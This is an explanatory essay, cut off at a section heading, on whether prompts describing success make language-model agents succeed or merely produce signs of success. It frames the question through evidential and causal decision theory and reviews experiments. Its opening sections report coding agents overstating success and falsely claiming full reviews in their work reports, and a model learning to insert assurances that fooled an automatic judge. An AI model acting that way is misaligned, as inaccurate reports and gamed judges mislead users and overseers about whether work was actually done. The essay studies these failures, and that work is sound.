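# Prompting language-model agents with descriptions of success: does it cause success or only signs of it?

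## Prompts that describe success, and what "managing the news" means

A language model is a program that continues text, and a prompt is the text a person gives it to continue or answer. People often write *success prompts*, which state, as if it were fact, that the writer of the answer is an expert, that the answer is correct or that the outcome was good. For example, someone who wants a bug fixed might tell a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands): "You are an elite engineer. This patch passed every test." No patch exists yet, so the person is describing a success they hope for as though it had already happened.

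The agent could then write a better patch than it otherwise would, or it could write the same poor patch and attach a more confident report, because confident reports usually accompany patches that pass. Someone who reads only the report may be unable to tell which happened.

Confident reports on poor work are common in any case. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of what the agents did, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Among 339 claims from cases in which a user objected and the agent then backed down, 69.3% overstated success. In one session, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted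 the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine discarded every database command it was supposed to run.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review, all small enough for the models to read in full. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not look at every file, and in 80.4% of those runs its final response either claimed a full review or did not mention that the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, all nine final reports that conflicted with the record claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with it.

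Neither Yang and colleagues nor Smyth and colleagues were testing success prompts, and Smyth and colleagues took care to keep their prompts neutral. These figures therefore can't settle what a success prompt does, but they show that current agents' accounts of their work don't always match the work itself, even without special encouragement. A prompt could therefore improve the account without changing the work.

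### Expertise, correctness, outcome

Success prompts differ in what they describe. An *expert persona* assigns expertise, as in "You are a world-class physicist". This is the most familiar sort, and AI companies have recommended it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to offer developers the example "You are a seasoned data scientist at a Fortune 500 company." Its 2025 guidance listed "enhanced accuracy" and a tailored tone among the reasons to give the model a role. The 2026 version, *Prompting best practices*, makes the more modest claim that a role focuses the model's "behavior and tone". A change of wording in a manual is weak evidence, but the older wording covers both possible effects on the patch, and the newer one no longer mentions accuracy.

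Other prompts describe the answer itself as correct. A person might end a question with "Here is the correct answer:" and let the model continue, or tell the model that the answer it is about to give is right. An *outcome statement* goes further and states a result, such as "The following patch passed all tests" or "This grant application was funded".

An expert's skill exists before the expert writes anything, and it is a cause of good work. Correctness is a property of the finished answer. A test result comes later still and depends on the patch, so a prompt that mentions the test result describes an effect of text the model hasn't written yet.

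These prompts describe success without giving an instruction. Unlike "This patch passed every test", the instruction "Run the tests before you report, and fix whatever fails" asks for a procedure, and a model that follows it will do something that bears on whether the patch works. People often mix descriptions and instructions, so an improvement after "You are a careful expert who checks each step" may come entirely from the checking.

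### How a prompt changes what a model writes

Developers make a language model by training it on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. To generate text, software picks a token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model with only this training is called a *base model*.

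This kind of prediction can require the skills needed to write the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page with the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A model needs a method for multiplying to continue that page accurately. For the same reason, a base model can, in principle, continue a good programmer's file with good code.

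Adding a sentence to a base model's prompt works by *conditioning*, which means restricting a probability distribution to the cases in which some statement holds. Suppose we had an archive of every patch that programmers have ever posted, each with its discussion, and kept only those whose discussion opens with the news that the tests passed. The remaining patches would be better on average, but they would also differ from the rest in ways that have little to do with quality. Some would have passed because the bug was trivial or the tests were thin, and most of their authors would sound pleased. A base model has learned regularities roughly like these, and it uses all of them together when it continues a prompt that opens with "passed every test".

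Current assistants are *post-trained models*, which developers make by training a base model further, on dialogues between a user and an assistant, to follow instructions and do tasks well. Marks and colleagues argue that the result is still a predictive model that simulates a character, though a more sharply defined one. This is a version of the *simulator account*, which holds that a language model continues a text by simulating the kind of process that would have written it. They are unsure how complete this account is. Post-training makes it harder to interpret a success prompt as pure conditioning, because an assistant may treat "You are an elite engineer" as a request about manner, or may already write as well as it can for every user, in which case the sentence would change little.

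A *language-model agent* is a model that runs in a loop. It writes a command, software runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. These results add facts that whoever wrote the prompt did not choose. If the prompt opens with "This patch passed every test", the same text may include a failing test a minute later.

### News value and efficacy

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Since the 1970s it has had an exact way to distinguish causing a good outcome from being a sign of one, which grew out of a disagreement about what makes an act best. Under *evidential decision theory*, the best act is the one that would be the best news, measured by ordinary conditional probability, while under *causal decision theory* it is the one the chooser expects to cause the best results. For most choices, the same act is best under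 both theories. Studying for an exam, for example, is good news about the result because it helps to produce it.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave each theory its own quantity in a 1978 paper, reprinted as Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981). Let A be an act, let O range over its possible outcomes, and let D(O) be the desirability of an outcome. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, writes out their two formulas:

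V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × D(O)

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × D(O)

V is the act's *news value*. P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome given the act, or P(O and A) divided by P(A). Among cases where someone performs the act, it is the share in which the outcome also occurs. U is the act's *efficacy*. The box and arrow stand for a conditional, so P(A □→ O) is the probability that "if I were to do A, O would happen" is true. Both formulas are weighted averages of the same desirabilities, and their weights differ only when the act and the outcome go together for some reason other than the act producing the outcome.

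Illness supplies the standard examples. In the 1950s tobacco companies put it about that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the wish to smoke. The story was false, but it makes a clean test case, and the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* attaches numbers to it. Take a person who believes the story, likes smoking a little and dreads cancer a great deal. Smoking without cancer is worth 1 to this person, neither smoking nor cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9, and cancer without even the pleasure of smoking −10. Because smokers tend to have the gene, the probability of cancer is 0.8 given that the person smokes and 0.2 given that they do not. The news values are then

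V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

and an evidential decision theorist who takes these numbers at face value would give up smoking. For efficacy the weights have to be the same in both rows, since on this story nothing the person does now can alter the gene. Suppose that the overall probability of cancer is 0.5:

U(smoke) = 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4

U(abstain) = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

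A causal decision theorist would smoke, because smoking comes out exactly one point ahead whatever probability is used in place of 0.5. The gene is a *confounder*, a hidden factor that influences both an act and an outcome, so that they occur together without one causing the other. Abstaining removes a symptom of the gene but doesn't change the person's risk.

Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, locates the disagreement in a single term. Split the state of the world into K, everything that the act cannot influence, and C, everything that it can. News value is then

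V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × Σ P(C | K and A) × D(K and C and A)

with the first sum running over K and the second over C. To get efficacy, replace P(K | A) with plain P(K) and leave the rest alone. Both theories thus give an act full credit for what it changes. Only the evidential theory also gives it credit for what it reveals about things that were settled beforehand.

The phrase "managing the news" comes from David Lewis, who objected in 1981 that evidential decision theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters the chooser can't control (*Causal decision theory*, reprinted 1988). Elsewhere he compared this policy to the ostrich. In a passage that *Egan and Agents* quotes, he complains that the evidential theorist declines a good thing although "doing so does not at all tend to prevent the evil".

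Lewis had in mind a family of puzzles named after the physicist William Newcomb. In Gallow's version, a game-show contestant may open one door, which hides either $1,000,000 or nothing, or open both that door and a second one, which certainly hides $10,000. The producers put the million in place earlier, and only if their software predicted that the contestant would leave the second door shut. The software is right 51% of the time. Opening one door therefore has a news value of $510,000 and opening both has one of $500,000, so the evidential theorist opens only the first, even though opening both yields $10,000 more whatever is behind it. The software is barely more accurate than a coin toss, so even a weak sign can make choosing by news value go wrong in Lewis's sense.

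Philosophers still dispute the case. Many think the contestant should open one door, and defenders of the evidential theory answer the medical examples with the "tickle defence": a person who notices the craving already has the bad news, so smoking adds none. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, side with Lewis but think he chose the wrong example, because some rival theories also favour one box in Newcomb's original puzzle for reasons unconnected with news. In their own example, captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture a prisoner. A light in his cell flashes red nine times in ten if they will torture him and one time in ten if they will not. There are two rounds, and the captors wipe his memory after the first. When he sees red, he may pay a dollar to make any later light red regardless of the coin, and he is sure that he would make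 the same choice each time he saw red. If he is someone who pays, the red light he sees may be rigged, so it is weaker evidence that he will be tortured. An evidential theorist would therefore pay, even though the coin has already landed and paying only makes the light less informative.

Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the calculation rests on a contested rule for reasoning after memory loss. Still, the purchase resembles an everyday case in which a manager gets a coding agent to write "all tests passed" at the end of every job. The manager will receive better news but know less about whether the tests passed.

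### When looking successful is succeeding

How much this matters for a success prompt depends on what the person wants from the text. Suppose they ask for a poem, and the prompt begins by saying that it won a prize. Whatever makes readers admire a poem is on the page, so if the model writes lines with the features that prize-winning poems have, the person more or less has what they asked for. The same is true of a wedding toast or a letter of condolence. In these cases the text is itself the product, so one that looks successful may already be mostly successful. A poem can have every mannerism of a prize-winner and still be dull, but the gap is small, and a reader can judge it by reading the poem.

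A program, by contrast, works or fails when a computer runs it. Good programmers tend to leave tidy names and assured comments, but a program can have both and still fail. A factual answer is true or false because of how the world is. In these cases success is a fact outside the text, and the text can have the marks of success without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that good decisions in general aim at "the good and not just signs of the good", and for a patch or a diagnosis those are two separate aims. Mathematical proofs are an awkward case, because a proof can succeed without anything happening off the page. But a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it strikes the reader, and an invalid proof can look excellent, so proofs belong with programs.

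A coding agent produces both a patch, which does something when it runs, and a report about the patch. If we apply the formulas to the act of writing "All tests pass", its news value is high among human programmers, since people who write it have usually seen the tests pass. Its efficacy is zero, because writing the sentence doesn't make any test pass. Rewriting the faulty line does have efficacy, though the change may look minor.

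A system can learn to produce signs of success without succeeding. Yang and colleagues mention Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model had to predict what a computer would display in response to an agent's commands. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from an automatic judge without making the predictions more accurate. This resulted from training with a judge that such assurances could mislead, and prompting is a much lighter intervention than training.

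There are three main positions on what success prompts do. The first is that they lead the model to manage the news, which means writing what usually accompanies success, whether or not writing it helps to bring success about. The second is that they lead the model to simulate a more capable author, whose better work then causes the success that the prompt described. The third is that "managing the news" is the wrong description, because it means choosing an act for what the act indicates, and a model that continues a text need not be choosing in that way.

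## The case that success prompts manage the news

Conditioning on success favours the signs of success as much as its causes, and a line of algebra shows why. Suppose that a base model has learned the statistics of its training text perfectly, and that someone prompts it with a statement of success S, such as "This patch passed every test". Let a stand for anything the model might write next, whether a line of code, a claim or a turn of phrase. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model writes a is

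P(a | S) ∝ P(a) × P(S | a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(a) is how often authors write a in this kind of text whatever the result, and P(S | a) is the share of texts containing a that ended in success. The prompt has no effect on P(a), so all of its influence runs through P(S | a).

That factor, P(S | a), is also the news value V(a) if success is worth 1 and failure 0. A model conditioned on success therefore multiplies the probability that authors would ordinarily write each phrase by the phrase's news value. The calculation doesn't include efficacy, the probability that writing a would cause success. This matches evidential decision theory only loosely, because the model samples phrases in proportion to these weights instead of always picking the one with the highest news value. Some writers on AI forums have nonetheless argued that agents built this way are evidential decision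 theorists.

A correct line of code has a high P(S | a) because it makes the patch work. A tidy note describing the patch has a high P(S | a) because careful programmers write tidy notes, and their patches tend to work. A reckless shortcut can also have a high P(S | a) if the recorded successes include people who took it and got lucky. In each case P(S | a) is a single number, which doesn't distinguish actions that cause success from habits of careful programmers or shortcuts that happened to be followed by success.

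Any competent model can write a tidy note or an assured sentence, but it may lack the knowledge or skill to write the correct line. So when a success prompt pushes a model toward all of these at once, the signs of success will appear in the output whether or not the causes do. Where only the signs appear, the text would be stronger evidence of success if a human had written it, but it is no more likely to succeed than before.

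### Experts, novices and a confident tone

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose experts wrote 200 of 1,000 answers to questions of one kind, and novices wrote the other 800. Experts are right 90% of the time and sound confident 90% of the time. For novices, both figures are 30%. Within each group, tone and correctness are independent, so a confident novice is no more likely to be right than a hesitant one.

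| Author | Right, confident | Right, hesitant | Wrong, confident | Wrong, hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 162 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| Novices | 72 | 168 | 168 | 392 |
| All | 234 | 186 | 186 | 394 |

Across the whole archive, 420 answers (42%) sound confident. A prompt that describes the answer as right selects only the right answers. There are also 420 of these, and 234 of them (56%) sound confident. The share of confident answers rises by 14 points, although confidence causes nothing. If an editor rewrote every hesitant answer in a confident voice, 420 answers would still be right. Expertise is the confounder, as the gene was in the smoking story. A confident tone has a news value of 0.56 and a hesitant one 0.32, but both have an efficacy of 0.42.

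The prompt's effect on accuracy depends on how well the model has learned the subject. Suppose the answer depends on a document that the experts had read but the model was never given. The prompt can still make the model sound confident 56% of the time instead of 42%, but the model has to guess, and its guesses are no more accurate than before. Its confident and hesitant guesses are right equally often, so its tone doesn't indicate which answers are right. If the model can tell right answers from wrong ones, the prompt can improve accuracy as well as make the tone more confident, because every answer in the filtered pile is right and conditioning pushes the model towards answers like those.

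Many questions fall somewhere between. A model may have learned how experts work without being able to tell beforehand which answers will turn out right. Experts wrote 180 of the 420 right answers and novices wrote the other 240, so such a model would write as an expert 43% of the time and as a novice otherwise. Its accuracy would rise from 42% to 56%. That is a real gain, but it falls well short of the 100% accuracy of the answers the model imitates, mostly because so many of them came from novices who happened to be right.

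Prompts that describe greater success make the answers sound more confident. If the prompt describes an author who also got the previous question right, experts make up 69% of the remaining authors, and the share of confident answers rises to 72%. Accuracy on the question about the unseen document still doesn't change.

If this argument is right, conditioning on a right answer will make a model show more of whatever traits mark competent authors in the training text. Often that trait is assurance, but it could equally be caution, jargon or a habit of citing sources. In a field where experts hedge more than novices do, for example, the model will hedge more.

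### Treating an output as evidence

The example so far involves one choice of tone, but a language model also conditions on every token it has already written. Suppose a model prompted with the statement that the answer is right happens to open in a confident tone. Experts wrote 162 of the 234 answers that are both right and confident, so the implied probability that an expert is writing rises from 43% to 69%. The increase is unjustified, because the model drew the tone at random and no expert took part.

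In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind analysed this problem with a game of two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert is told which box holds the prize and opens it. A model then trains on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told. The model learns that, in the recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

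When the model chooses for itself, it has no tip, so it picks a box at random. If it picks box 1, it predicts with certainty that the prize is there, because P(prize | box 1) = 1 in the recordings, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. They say the model conditions on its own choice as if it were the choice of someone who knew where the prize was.

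Their remedy is to treat the act as an intervention, which they write do(box 1). This notation marks a choice that someone sets from outside, so that the choice no longer tells us anything about its usual causes. The calculation then weights each arrangement of the boxes by its plain probability:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

This is the same replacement that turns news value into efficacy in Gallow's formula, with the contents of the boxes as K.

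A success prompt doesn't help in this game. Every recording ends with the prize, so telling the model that the prize turned up still leaves each box with a 50% chance of holding it. The model opens one at random, confidently predicting the prize, and finds the frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues make the same point more generally about systems that act by conditioning on a goal. Whoever sets the goal is also acting, without seeing the hidden facts. But a model that conditions on the goal draws conclusions about those facts, as if the goal were a report from someone who had watched the whole episode.

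The error can reinforce itself over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in their model pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the system pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its pull as evidence of what the expert knows, the pull multiplies the odds that lever 3 is the best, compared with any other given lever, by six. Losing is only a third as likely on the best lever, so the odds still double overall. If the system treats its pull as an intervention, it drops the factor of six, and the loss correctly cuts the odds to a third.

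In one of three sample runs with ordinary conditioning, the system pulled lever 3 nineteen times out of twenty and collected five payouts, although lever 1 was the best. Another run settled mostly on lever 2. All three runs that used interventions had settled on lever 1 by the end. Three runs of twenty pulls are weak statistical evidence, but the doubling follows from the probabilities.

Language has the same structure, because people write from knowledge that doesn't appear on the page. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined chatbot at a fast-food restaurant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it to tacos. The sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" is good evidence about the menu if the restaurant's staff wrote it, but no evidence if a model sampled it. A model that conditions on its whole context treats it as evidence either way. Ortega and colleagues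 acknowledge that the harm is slight wherever the context reveals the hidden facts. With the full menu in the prompt, for example, the model's own sentence would distort little. The harm should likewise be smaller for a coding agent that has just read a test log than for one that reports before running anything.

### The trader, Maxwell and the padlock

By 2024 this was still mostly theory. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) restated it for systems built by conditioning a model on a reward, then trained some of these systems. Their opening example is an expert stock trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall and buys or sells accordingly. A model trained on the trades and profits, but not the trader's information, learns that profit follows every trade. When the model trades in the expert's place, it forecasts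 a profit every time but loses money half the time.

They also give a version for language models. Someone asks about a research paper whose author the model doesn't know. The model guesses "Maxwell", and the guess becomes part of the text. People who write that Maxwell is the author of a paper have usually checked, so the model treats its guess as evidence and reaffirms it in later sentences. By the same reasoning, adding "Here is the correct answer:" before the guess makes the problem worse. In human writing, a name that follows those words is even more likely to be right, so the model treats its own guess as stronger evidence.

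For their main test, Douglas and colleagues built a game around a padlock with 15 binary switches. The player flips one switch per turn, and the lock opens when the switches match a secret code. Ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and the other five vary. The researchers trained a small model on games played by experts who always know the whole code and so never need more than 15 flips. The model could learn the ten fixed positions from these games but not the other five. When the model played, the researchers conditioned it on opening the lock by setting a token at the start of the sequence to "success", a one-token outcome statement.

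They then compared the model's predicted chance that the lock was about to open with the true chance. Their delusion measure is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, where zero means a perfect match. The model scored 1.39, the same as a forecaster who was certain of success when the real chance was one in four. The model opened the lock in 16.3% of games.

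The researchers next trained the model further on its own attempts, marking each one as a failure if the lock stayed shut. The delusion measure fell to 0.18, and the success rate was 17.1%. A comparison model trained only on random play opened the lock 0.05% of the time.

The model had thus learned the ten fixed positions from the expert data, which was useful. It had also learned to predict success after flipping the last few switches, which was accurate for the experts but not for the model. Retraining removed most of these false predictions but barely changed the success rate, because the model still had no access to the five hidden positions. Flipping five switches one after another covers six of their 32 possible settings, or 19%, so both success rates are about what one would expect from copying an expert's sweep without the expert's knowledge. Before retraining, the model predicted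 success despite having a poor chance of opening the lock, which is close to the effect of a success prompt under the news-management position.

Besides hidden facts about the world, the quality of the player's later moves can also cause trouble. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a game in which a player lays three cards, each a heart or a diamond. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that opens with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a heart opening wins half the time and a diamond opening only a quarter, because most of them lay a heart later. A model that has learned from these players and is conditioned on winning therefore opens with a heart two times in three. Yet if the model opened with a diamond, it would lay two more and win every time. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. P(S | a) measures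 how well a move turns out for the average author, who may be worse than the simulated one. Similarly, "This patch passed every test" could steer a model away from an ambitious repair that programmers usually botch, even if the model could do it correctly.

In another of their experiments, conditioning on success did improve play. They trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and tested it against an opponent who moved at random, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. Without conditioning, the model averaged 0.57 when it moved first and 0.33 when it moved second. Conditioned on victory, it averaged 0.71 and 0.62. Conditioning helped here because both players see the whole board, and the position contains everything that decides the result. Two rounds of training on its own games raised the conditioned model's scores further, to 0.83 and 0.68.

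Douglas and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining of this kind leads to the best available play, provided the model starts with some chance of making every move. They point out that the usual methods for turning a base model into an assistant already train it on its own outputs, which considerably limits the argument. A base model that conditions on "This answer is correct" may behave like the padlock player before retraining, but post-training has already adjusted an assistant to the consequences of its own answers, at least for the kinds of task developers trained it on.

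### Luck

P(S | a) depends partly on luck, even when the player knows everything relevant to the choice. Suppose the player can take either a sure payment of 60 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth only 10 on average, but it is the only way to earn 100, so every run that fits the description "a run that earned 100" includes the gamble. A model conditioned on that description will therefore gamble every time and get nothing in nine cases out of ten. If the prompt had instead described a run that earned 60, the model would have made the better choice and taken the sure payment, even though the described result is less impressive.

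*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examined this failure in systems that choose actions by conditioning on a stated result. One of its test environments is a form of Connect Four against an opponent who plays perfectly, except for a small chance of failing to block the rightmost column. The player moves first and can always win by playing well to the end. Stacking four pieces in that column wins sooner, but only if the opponent fails to block. Quick wins in the data come from games where this gamble worked, so conditioning on a quick win favours the gamble over sound play.

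Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives the general reason. Selecting successful runs also selects "lucky draws", and a system that imitates those runs can copy their actions but not their luck. In one example, 99 of 100 options are volatile, with results that cluster near 0 and 1 and average 0.5, while the last reliably gives about 0.9. Conditioning on a fairly high result picks out the reliable option and improves performance a good deal. Conditioning on a still higher result favors the volatile options, which reach it more often, and the system ends up doing worse than if it had chosen at random. Russo proves that exact conditioning on the true aim can't lower the rate of success, so luck does damage when the prompt describes something other than what the person wants.

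This matters more for agents than for models that only write text. Russo observes that when a model only writes, each token is added to the text and no outside event intervenes. But an agent that runs commands depends on servers, flaky tests and other people's code. The prompt "This was fixed in one attempt, in under a minute" describes the kind of run in which a hasty guess happened to work.

### Tests on large language models

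These demonstrations are small. The box game and the slot machine are calculations with no trained network, the padlock model has three layers, and the noughts-and-crosses model has 2.68 million parameters, where large language models have billions. Douglas and colleagues said the next step was to test full-scale language models. Since 2025 several groups have tested parts of the mechanism on such models. They measured whether a model's own outputs act as evidence that affects what it writes next, though they did not set out to test success prompts.

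*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest test. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose which of two latitudes was correct for a given city, and then asked for a final answer. In some trials the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx". Seeing the answer gave the model no new information, since it had just produced that answer from the same knowledge. Yet its confidence in the answer, measured from its token probabilities, rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all the trials, including those with added advice from a fictitious second model, it changed its mind 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck more closely to answers they could see.

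This looks like the Maxwell case but fits the theory imperfectly. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, with Gemma changing the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. On the account of Ortega and colleagues, a model should give weight to another system's answer, which is an observation, and none to its own, but Gemma did the reverse. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the cause is a drive for self-consistency. Gemma could still recover when it plainly knew better. When they replaced its first answer with the wrong one on a trivial task, picking which of two numbers is even, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time.

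*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error, such as "one plus one is three", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Fourteen open models without reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5% less often, on average, when the error was in their own reply, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 41.4% less often. Tsui also took errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, rather than planted ones, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, which suggests that models may often leave mistakes in place because they fail to recognize them.

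Tsui attributes the gap to post-training examples, which almost never show an author stating something false and then taking it back. That explanation is consistent with conditioning. In polished text, a stated result is nearly always followed by text that relies on it, so a model that continues the text in the usual way will rely on it too. But Tsui also found that adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of the gap. People write "Wait" when they have noticed something, so the word is itself only a sign of rethinking, yet adding it made the models rethink. According to the news-management argument, signs can appear without the causes they normally accompany. Here, adding the sign also produced the cause, because the models could already correct the error.

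A model's stated confidence can also influence its later steps even when it is a poor guide to whether the earlier ones were right. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families rated their confidence at each step of a solution. The ratings rarely reflected a wrong step. But when the researchers cut solutions off at the error and inserted ratings of their own, the models could act on the doubt those ratings expressed.

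An agent's own history can act as a prompt that describes success or failure. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with assigned numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after a clean record, did worse after a faulty one. The models continued the pattern of errors, as conditioning predicts. Because the record affected their accuracy rather than their tone, the result gives some support to the hope that describing good work will bring good work.

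Bandit experiments most closely resemble the slot-machine example of Ortega and colleagues. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) showed Google's Gemma 2 models a history of choices among ten buttons in which one button appeared repeatedly. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, then chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it settled on the best button it had tried so far and left others untested. Scale therefore reduced the tendency to repeat the most frequent choice. This result concerns a different setup from the one Douglas and colleagues had in mind when they argued that scale wouldn't help, since even a perfect predictor of expert data would make the error. Gemma 2 had not trained on an expert's button-pressing.

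Training on a model's own attempts also helps in large models, as the padlock result would suggest. Sinha and colleagues found no effect of past errors in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They suggest that the training may have shifted the models from producing the most likely continuation of the text towards succeeding at the task. Alternatively, the models may be protected because their earlier reasoning is removed from the record and they reason afresh at each turn. Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on the rewards its own choices earned, and it explored more, though still too little.

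The remedy has a problem of its own, however. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on bandit games by reinforcement learning settled on a favourite option sooner than the original model did, and more often abandoned the best option for good. An agent that has learned to stop exploring early will miss any later result showing that its first answer was wrong.

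## The case that success prompts select a more capable author

In the invented archive of experts and novices, a prompt that described a right answer made the tone more confident and also raised the share of expert authors from 20% to 43%. People who hold the simulator account think this shift toward expert authors is the main effect of a success prompt. They think a language model has learned to write as many different authors, some far more capable than others, and that a well-chosen description of an expert would make it work through the problem as an expert does.

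The account grew out of early experience with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, and writers on AI forums gave it its present form in 2022. Their argument begins with training, which favours realistic text over correct text because a base model does well if it predicts what people wrote, whether or not they were right. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) gives the riddle "What's brown and sticky?" as an example. A perfect model of the internet would answer "a stick", because people do, although sticks aren't sticky. Nardo adds that a better model is more likely to repeat a common misconception, because it more accurately predicts what people who hold it would write.

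A model may therefore give an average answer to a plain question even when it could have produced a better one. Proponents of this account compare the model to the laws of physics, and the simulated author to a student taking an exam in a world governed by those laws. One student's failure doesn't show that every student in that world would fail, and one bad answer likewise shows little about what the model would write after a different prompt. A simulated author can't be more competent than the model, but it can be less competent, because a model that predicts text very well can also predict a weak student's paper, mistakes included.

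In the best-known supporting anecdote, an early user told a GPT model to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself, and the first thing it wrote was the correct answer. This is weak evidence, because a model's output is partly random and another try without the instruction might have succeeded too. Stronger evidence from the same period is that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like a Python program calling the sort function than when it asked for a sorted list. A person sorting a list by hand sometimes makes mistakes, and a model simulating such a person will make them too. The Python prompt described a process that hardly ever fails, without mentioning success.

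### A crowd of possible authors

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the same idea as role play. A developer can turn a base model into a simple chatbot by putting a description of a helpful assistant before the conversation. The most plausible continuation is then what we would expect from someone who fits that description. An expert persona adds a line to the description, which should change what we would expect.

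They warn against picturing a chatbot as an actor who has prepared a single part, and illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. When the chatbot has supposedly thought of an object and the user gives up, it names one that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never settled on one. In the same way, it never settles on an author. An expert persona changes how likely each possible author is, but any particular answer may still come from a weaker one.

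Shanahan and colleagues also discuss a case where the role can't help. Suppose a model finished training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and can't look anything up. Asked for the current champions while playing a knowledgeable assistant, it answers France, who won in 2018. A knowledgeable person would know the right answer or admit to not knowing. The model is simulating someone who was knowledgeable in 2018, and it answers with the confidence that was appropriate then. On the simulator account, as on the news-management position, a prompt can't supply a missing fact.

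### The masterful French translator

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, ran an early test of a success prompt. They argued that prompts mostly locate abilities a model has already learned. A few sample sentences can't teach anyone French, so a model that translates well when prompted must already have been able to translate. They gave two sizes of GPT-3 a standard set of French sentences and scored the English output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. One prompt gave the French phrase followed by "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:"

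| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's original format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Only the labels "French:" and "English:" | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Masterful translator | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The masterful translator prompt scored 10.6 points higher than the original prompt on the smaller model and 14.2 higher on the larger, and did better than ten worked examples. But a prompt with just two bare labels did nearly as well on the smaller model and slightly better on the larger. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that the original prompt often failed completely, with the model writing another French sentence or a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in. Both of the better prompts made clear that an English translation came next, which probably accounts for most of the gain. The praise itself added at most three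 points, and only on the smaller model.

The result supports the general claim that prompts bring out ability a plain request leaves unused. It gives much less support to the idea that calling the author masterful brings out that ability. Reynolds and McDonell's explanation is that a base model's output covers all the ways any person might continue the text, so a good prompt has to rule out the unwanted ones. A list of virtues may do this badly. They imagine a user who asks for a thorough tutor that points out mistakes, and gets a comic dialogue in which the tutor always finds the user wrong and becomes increasingly exasperated. They expect an ordinary scene between a teacher and a student to work more reliably, because it implies the same virtues and leaves less room for a comic reading.

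### When the label "expert" helps

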